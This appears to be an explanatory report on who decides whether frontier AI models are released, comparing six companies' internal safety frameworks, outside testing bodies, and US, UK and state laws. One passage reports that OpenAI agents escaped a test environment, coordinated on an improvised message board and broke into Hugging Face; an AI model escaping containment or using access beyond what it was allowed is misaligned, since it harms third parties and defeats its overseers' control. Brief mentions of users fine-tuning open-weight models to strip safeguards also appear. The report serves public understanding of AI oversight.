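# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released, and what outside testing can and cannot do about it

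## What is a frontier model release, and what kinds of outside power could bear on it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many jobs, such as writing text, writing computer code and answering scientific questions. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to selected partners, paying customers or the public, or as files that anyone can download. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the company decides whether to release its model. Government institutes and independent researchers often examine the model beforehand, but the company does not need their consent.

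A company makes a series of decisions about releasing a frontier model over months, and an outsider could hold any of several different kinds of power over those decisions.

### The life of a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower data and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until the model meets its specification. The resources needed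 to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company approaching release usually has a lot of money at stake.

The developer then builds a product around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such products often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. This matters for testing because the bare model may do things that the finished product blocks.

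A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and the company may let the model read its private code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. Internal deployment often comes before release, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. Kwon and Casper worry mainly that outsiders cannot see what happens during internal use. Once a product is on sale, users report problems and journalists and rivals investigate it, but a model used only internally gets no such scrutiny. A legal power that takes effect only at release therefore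 comes too late to affect anything the model does before then.

Testing overlaps with all of these steps. The research nonprofit METR compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Outsiders can take part when the developer grants testing access, which is permission to run the model, usually before release. The model may come with or without its safeguards, and access may or may not include internal documents. When the US government's testing centre, CAISI, announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, it said that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do, including tasks its developer has trained it to refuse.

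The first outsiders to use the model for real work are often a small group. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites this case as an example of a company declining a public release. Such staged releases are common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that seven developers describe their release stages. Google says it tests a model internally, then gives trusted outside testers access, and then opens it to a small portion of its users.

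Giving partners access to a model already counts as release, since the model has left the company, and the US government treats it the same way. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The government's access is therefore timed to precede the partners' access rather than the public launch, which may come much later or never.

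General release can take two forms. Most developers of the leading models host them, keeping the weights on machines they control and giving customers access through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

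A model can change after either form of release. Developers of hosted models study how people use them, fine-tune them further and connect them to new sources of information, so a test result from the spring may not apply to the model customers use in the autumn. Each substantial update raises the question of release again, and the developer largely decides how seriously to take it. Kwon and Casper note that under the European Union's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, a company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the company also judges which changes are material.

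The last stage is withdrawal, and the developer's options depend on how the model was released. The developer of a hosted model can tighten its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down entirely. Zhang observes that the developer loses these options once people have downloaded the weights, because they can copy, modify and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight. The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies will still work. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical defences can only make harmful modification take more work.

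The power to withdraw a hosted model after release can partly substitute for the power to block its release, though harm can happen before the model is withdrawn. Published weights can't be withdrawn in this way, so an outside power has to act before publication to have much effect. This concern applies to strong models as well as weak ones. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six months to a year.

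### The rules companies write for themselves

Developers tie many of these decisions to their own safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025.

Most of the twelve policies rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger protection. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, covers a model that meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), monitoring use and restricting access.

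Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment. The company that makes these commitments also chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and judges, usually through an internal committee, whether the safeguards are good enough. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds.

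### The outside bodies

Four organisations outside the companies matter most:

- UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, renamed CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) in autumn 2026.
- METR is an American research nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own and tracks developers' safety frameworks.
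- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Seven powers an outsider might hold

People who call for "independent oversight" of AI may mean any of the following powers. The examples come from outside AI, where most of these powers are routine.

| Power | What the holder can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Require the company to disclose certain facts | A doctor who suspects measles must notify the health authorities |
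| To test | Examine the product directly | A surveyor inspects a house before a sale and reports to the buyer |
| To publish | Put the findings before the public | A crash-test body publishes how well each car protected the dummies |
| To receive a reasoned answer | Oblige the recipient to say what it will do about a finding, or why it will do nothing | A coroner in England who reports a continuing danger is owed a written response, normally within 56 days |
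| To delay | Hold up a release for a limited time | Companies planning a large US merger must usually wait 30 days while competition officials look at it |
| To veto | Prevent a release until the holder consents | A medicines regulator keeps a new drug off the market until it approves it |
| To recall | Restrict or withdraw something already available | An aviation regulator grounds an aircraft type already in service |

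Real regulators tend to hold several of these powers at once. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI with road safety, where the US agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data but also sets national safety standards. Kwon and Casper make a comparison with the American medicines regulator, which can refuse a drug. Companies must submit their trial plans and results to it before and during testing, and a regulator with no right to such information would be mostly guessing when it used its veto.

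The weaker powers can still have large effects. A surveyor has no authority over a house sale, but a bad report can end one because the buyer takes it seriously. Much of outside testers' influence over AI companies works the same way, and it lasts as long as the company, its customers or a government chooses to take their findings seriously.

In the United States and the United Kingdom, outside testers with access to a frontier model can normally test it and sometimes publish their findings. No outside body in either country has a standing veto over a model's release.

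Of the kinds of outside power, the right to be told is the most established in American law, through state legislation. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. New York's comparable law takes effect in January 2027. But Kwon and Casper found that both laws call for summaries of risk without the underlying evaluation data, and provide no independent way to check what a company reports.

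Outside testing depends on the developers' agreement. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that by May 2026 all five of the major American developers had agreed to let CAISI examine models before public release, but that participation was voluntary and CAISI lacked permanent legal standing. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because, as the Associated Press reported, the companies can limit their access or stop using them.

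The government, as well as the company, can stop an outside tester from publishing its findings. The Hindustan Times reported in June 2026 (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments. CAISI continued testing, but in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped publishing its research.

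A right to a reasoned answer would be a modest addition to CAISI's powers, but CAISI does not have it. Transformer wrote in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has more money and, in Transformer's judgement, more influence across government, but it also lacks direct regulatory powers.

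Developers can decline to take part in the 30-day process in the June executive order, so it is not a power to delay in the table's sense. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the American medicines regulator, as Tech Policy Press recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under section 3(c) of the final text, however, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress can still pass a licensing law.

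It has not done so. The White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. In early December, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a federal law.

Notable exceptions are the US export-control directive of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline, and the enforcement powers the European Commission has had since August 2026.

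## Who inside each company decides, and who there can stop a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a frontier model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft also leave ordinary release decisions to executives or internal councils. The companies differ mainly in who oversees those people. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, a power that two state attorneys general secured when the company restructured in 2025. Anthropic has a trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company. At the other four, only senior management and an ordinary corporate board oversee the decision.

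### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to unusually capable agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that only OpenAI's staff will use, and to major changes in an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights. A covered release goes through five steps:

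1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They set in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of capability.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.
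3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which protections cover each route and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions.
5. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

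OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up the final decision on a release, because the company's leadership can decide without it. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, so a member who opposes a launch is arguing with the people who decide whether that member keeps the seat.

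The group does influence the evidence. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. It mostly sees a report written by other employees, so which raw results it sees depends on what it thinks to ask for.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for a major release. For models above the "High" threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

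In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under this framework, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. But the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a deployment, so it adds no new decision-maker for an American release.

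### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee is a group of OpenAI directors that the board set up in May 2024. OpenAI has described the committee's power in different ways. In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under the framework that followed in April, the committee could review decisions and demand reports, but the board held the power to reverse a decision. A committee that has to persuade the full board, which includes the chief executive, Sam Altman, is a weaker check than one that can act alone.

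The restructuring of October 2025 settled the question in the committee's favour, at least on paper. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit controlled that arm, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who police charities in their states, were examining the change. They agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of commitments. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's terms, and Delaware News (2025) carried Delaware's. Four of the commitments bear on releases:

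- The committee stays with the nonprofit and does not move to the new corporation.
- It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
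- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and may observe the corporation's board meetings.

The second commitment lets the committee go beyond enforcing the framework and stop a model that has passed every test, if its members think the tests missed something. The third is hard to apply because a director who wants to launch can argue that the model will benefit people, which is an argument about the mission. The duty also falls on directors, but the framework lets the chief executive delegate the launch decision to someone who may not be a director.

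Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, audited OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The audit, written by people from two advocacy groups, interprets the terms as giving the committee a contractual right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. This would be stronger than a power to halt, because a release that needed approval would wait until the committee acted instead of going ahead by default. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

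The two state attorneys general got OpenAI to commit to preserving its committee's power, which the company had granted and could have taken away. They also obtained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, 21 days' notice of certain changes to the company's control or mission, and the right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but no say over individual models.

### Has the committee used its power?

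The committee has delayed releases, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

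Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that an internal check at any of the six companies has worked. It suggests that the committee looks at models before launch rather than waiting for complaints. But Kolter was describing delays, and the public does not know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee has ever considered a release that would have cost OpenAI a lot to stop.

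The committee's independence is also limited. At the time of the September audit, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but had not done so by September. Although Altman is the only director who works for the company, the audit found that a majority of directors had business ties to OpenAI or holdings in the sector. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

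The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a blunter objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. Kolter's later testimony weakens that claim by showing that part of the nonprofit has at least asked the company to wait, and that the company did.

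A more practical worry is that the committee may lack information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation, though it had hired people to make grants. The framework lets the committee demand reports from leadership, but the committee has no testers of its own and has to know what to ask about.

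In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A committee that looks mainly at launches could easily have missed these events because they all happened before release.

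### What changed after August 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The measures OpenAI described that day were mostly technical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes three that do not change who can approve a release: stricter isolation of models in testing, a pause in some work and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

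OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This is weak evidence because the entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. If it is right, the formal decision chain stays the same, but the people who produce the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group may now answer to managers with other goals.

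The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the existing framework. The "Critical" level, the one above "High", is for models that could create a new kind of severe threat. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 text therefore remains the best public guide to who decides, although it predates the restructuring and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

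In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any Critical model until it had specified what safeguards such a model needs. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without updating the framework, and chose the safeguards as it went along. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. So the people the rules are meant to restrain can rewrite them or leave them out of date.

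OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a review at each stage of a model's life. A model must now pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to reach customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The post is vaguer about who reviews the result. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Read literally, this makes the group's involvement optional, whereas under the 2025 framework, every covered release goes through the group. The wording may just be loose, since the sentence also covers decisions made during training. The promised new framework would need to make clear whether the group must review every release.

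### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules have changed more than OpenAI's. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a senior person called the Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of carrying out the policy, and staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Staff tested a model and wrote a report on its capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether to deploy it. They had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need permission from either.

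The officer, Jared Kaplan, took the post in 2024 and is one of Anthropic's founders. A founder has the standing to disagree with the chief executive that a junior compliance manager might lack, but also has a large personal interest in the company's success.

Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, and its policy page dates the latest update to 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). The new version relies on Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, compares these with system cards, the technical documents that companies publish when they launch a model. Both describe threats, test results and protections, but a Risk Report also gives Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can use a Risk Report to tell the public that the industry as a whole is running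 an unacceptable risk, even while it continues to develop and deploy models itself.

Version 3.0 gives the board and the Trust a stronger role in one situation. GovAI explain that both must approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that its model adds to what other companies' models already create. GovAI describe this as an additional commitment for special cases, which implies that management still makes the decision in ordinary cases.

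The extra check is sensible here because a company that wants to launch can easily accept the argument that others have already released something as dangerous. If every developer accepts it, standards fall everywhere. The weakness is that management writes the report, and approval isn't needed if management concludes that a model is safe enough without comparing it to competitors' models.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic also appoints outside experts to review some Risk Reports. These reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning in public, but Anthropic makes the final decision.

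#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial interest some control over the company. It designed the Trust to have five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Their main power is to elect directors, and Anthropic planned for them to choose a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

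The trustees are more financially independent than anyone else involved in release decisions at the six companies. They hold no shares, they don't work for Anthropic and the chief executive cannot remove them. But their influence over a release is usually slow and indirect. They can elect directors who care about safety, and those directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, but the model will often be out before that happens. The approval rule in version 3.0 is the clearest case in which they could stop a release directly, by refusing approval.

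A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the arrangement worked badly, which is reasonable for an untested design. But it makes the Trust's power depend partly on shareholders choosing not to use this option.

Like OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trustees and directors judge a release from documents that their own company's staff prepare. Neither the Trust nor the board is publicly known to have blocked a release. This could be because management has never proposed one that the trustees or directors would have refused, or because they have been unwilling to refuse, and the public record doesn't show which.

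### Google DeepMind

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the passage METR quotes, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to cause harm in that way.

Under version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, staff test models for signs that they are approaching one of these levels. When a model reaches a level for misuse, staff develop protections and write a safety case. The company releases the model only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind has several internal councils that could fill this role, including an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg.

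On paper this gives the council more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises, because a release requires the council's approval. It is hard to know how much this difference matters in practice. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "appropriate corporate governance body" which council will decide on a given model or what happens if its members disagree. The councils are made up of company insiders, and Google's senior management and the board of its parent, Alphabet, have authority over them. No trust or nonprofit has a role. Google DeepMind publishes model cards (short technical summaries) and has issued separate reports on how its leading models measured up against the framework. None of its councils is publicly known to have refused a release.

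### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The details below come from the policies in force at the time of METR's December 2025 comparison, and the companies may have revised them since.

At Meta, the teams that built a model assess it with help from reviewers in other disciplines. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further protections. Meta also committed to stop developing any model that reaches its "critical" threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. Its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival model with the same abilities could weaken the case for stopping. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so no one inside the company can overrule him if he gets involved in a release decision.

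Microsoft's arrangement is the closest to OpenAI's. Its staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical and prepare a recommendation. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft's board oversees those executives as it oversees the rest of the business.

xAI has assigned particular risks to named "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing them. It is less clear who takes the final decision. xAI wrote that its framework outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in xAI's policy but none for halting development, whereas the policies of the other five companies contain both. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs it, and the company has described no internal body with the power to overrule him.

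These three companies publish their frameworks and some documentation of their models. California's law also requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Readers can learn from these reports what a company concluded about the risk, but usually not who argued against the release or what evidence they had.

### How outside graders rate these arrangements

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median score was 18%.

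The median score for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the best practice found among its peers on every governance criterion. The gap between these two scores was the widest in the study. Companies could make most of the improvement by copying one another, and none of it requires a scientific breakthrough.

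Few of the twelve companies had an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to challenge risky decisions and who does not profit directly from the business that creates the risk. Banks commonly have one. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft scored 25%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which checks whether staff follow the company's own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

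The scores measure written promises, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its policy. They also had to make subjective judgements, and they based their criteria on a risk-management framework that SaferAI's own staff had helped to write. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, and they give only a partial picture of OpenAI because they don't cover its strongest check, which comes from its agreement with the attorneys general. A low score is still useful to outsiders, because if a policy doesn't specify who can refuse a release, they can't tell whether that person was overruled.

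### The six companies compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft describe their policies as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Company | Who tests and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Has that check publicly held up a release? | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff test; the Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints, recommends | Chief executive or a designee | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, made up of part-time directors; the board | Yes: its chair testified to two formal requests for delay, without naming the models | Test results, safeguards and reasons for release, with redactions |
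| Anthropic | Staff test and write Risk Reports | Management; under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the board and the Trust must both approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | None known | System cards and Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Staff test and write a safety case | An internal council | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | None known | Model cards and some reports on its framework |
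| Meta | Product and research teams, with reviewers from other disciplines | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | None known | Its framework and model documentation |
| xAI | Staff, with "risk owners" for particular dangers | Not clearly stated | Elon Musk | None known | Its framework and model cards |
| Microsoft | Staff rate the model and prepare a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Senior management and the board | None known | Its framework and model documentation |

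## Why does the law leave the decision with the developer?

Under American and British law, a company can generally sell a product without getting permission first, unless a specific law requires it. The company may still have to meet safety standards, and people it harms can sue. Medicines are an exception. In 1938, a year after a liquid medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress first required American companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Neither Congress nor Parliament has passed an equivalent law for frontier models, so the decision stays with the developer.

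Politicians have had several chances to change this since 2023. They have asked developers for promises, reports and published policies, but have not enacted a law that requires developers to get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

### Promises and reports, 2023 to 2025

Some people in the industry took licensing seriously at first. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It suggested that governments could let a supervisory authority punish companies that broke safety standards, or could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development too. It also warned that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed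 to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

In July 2023 the White House accepted voluntary pledges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to have their systems tested inside and outside the company before release and to share information about risks. The companies did not promise to wait for a tester's consent before releasing a system.

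President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it was protecting the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Officials could learn from these reports that a model was dangerous before its release, but the order gave them no power to block the release.

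In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the strongest voluntary commitment of the period because it covers the release decision itself and can rule a release out. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, as they do in the frameworks described in the previous section, many of which grew out of this agreement.

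The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a general order that cancelled many of his predecessor's. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Order 14110. Three states later used the 10^26 figure from Order 14110 to define a frontier model.

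### The British position

The UK also left the decision with developers. In a 2023 white paper, the Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, communications and data protection, rather than legislate for AI models specifically. These regulators can act when someone uses a model in their field, but none licenses the model itself.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim more cautiously. The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill since. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for an AI regulator in 2023 and again in 2025, but bills without government support rarely pass, and neither became law.

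UK AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers created it inside a government department, but they cannot give it the power to block releases without an Act of Parliament.

### California's veto

California made the most serious early attempt at binding American rules when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have made developers send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It would also have required developers to be able to shut those models down.

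The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, but developers would not have needed the board's approval for each release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to build them (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He mainly disagreed with the bill about which models the state should regulate. He did not have to decide whether a regulator should approve releases, because the bill did not propose that.

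### What three states now require

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. All three put their main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

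| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the safety framework |
| Safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Report on each new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
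| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| State approval before release | No | No | No |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The developer can therefore publish the report at the moment it releases the model, and the state may learn of the risks when everyone else does.

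California also requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can pass on reports of serious incidents, but the law gives it no power to stop the internal use or the release that follows.

The duty to comply with a published framework has more force. If a company promises in its framework to withhold any model above a certain risk level and then releases one, it breaks the law. However, California can fine it no more than $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The company can also change the promise. All three laws allow 30 days to publish a material change to a framework and the reasons for it. On that wording, a company could relax a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change afterwards,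 as long as it didn't lie about its compliance in the meantime.

The laws also assume that the developer decides whether to release a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The California and New York laws use the same words. Legislators regulated how a company explains its decision but left the decision with the company. California's legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach, finding that public safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

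#### New York's deleted ban

New York came closer to limiting releases directly. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill barring developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

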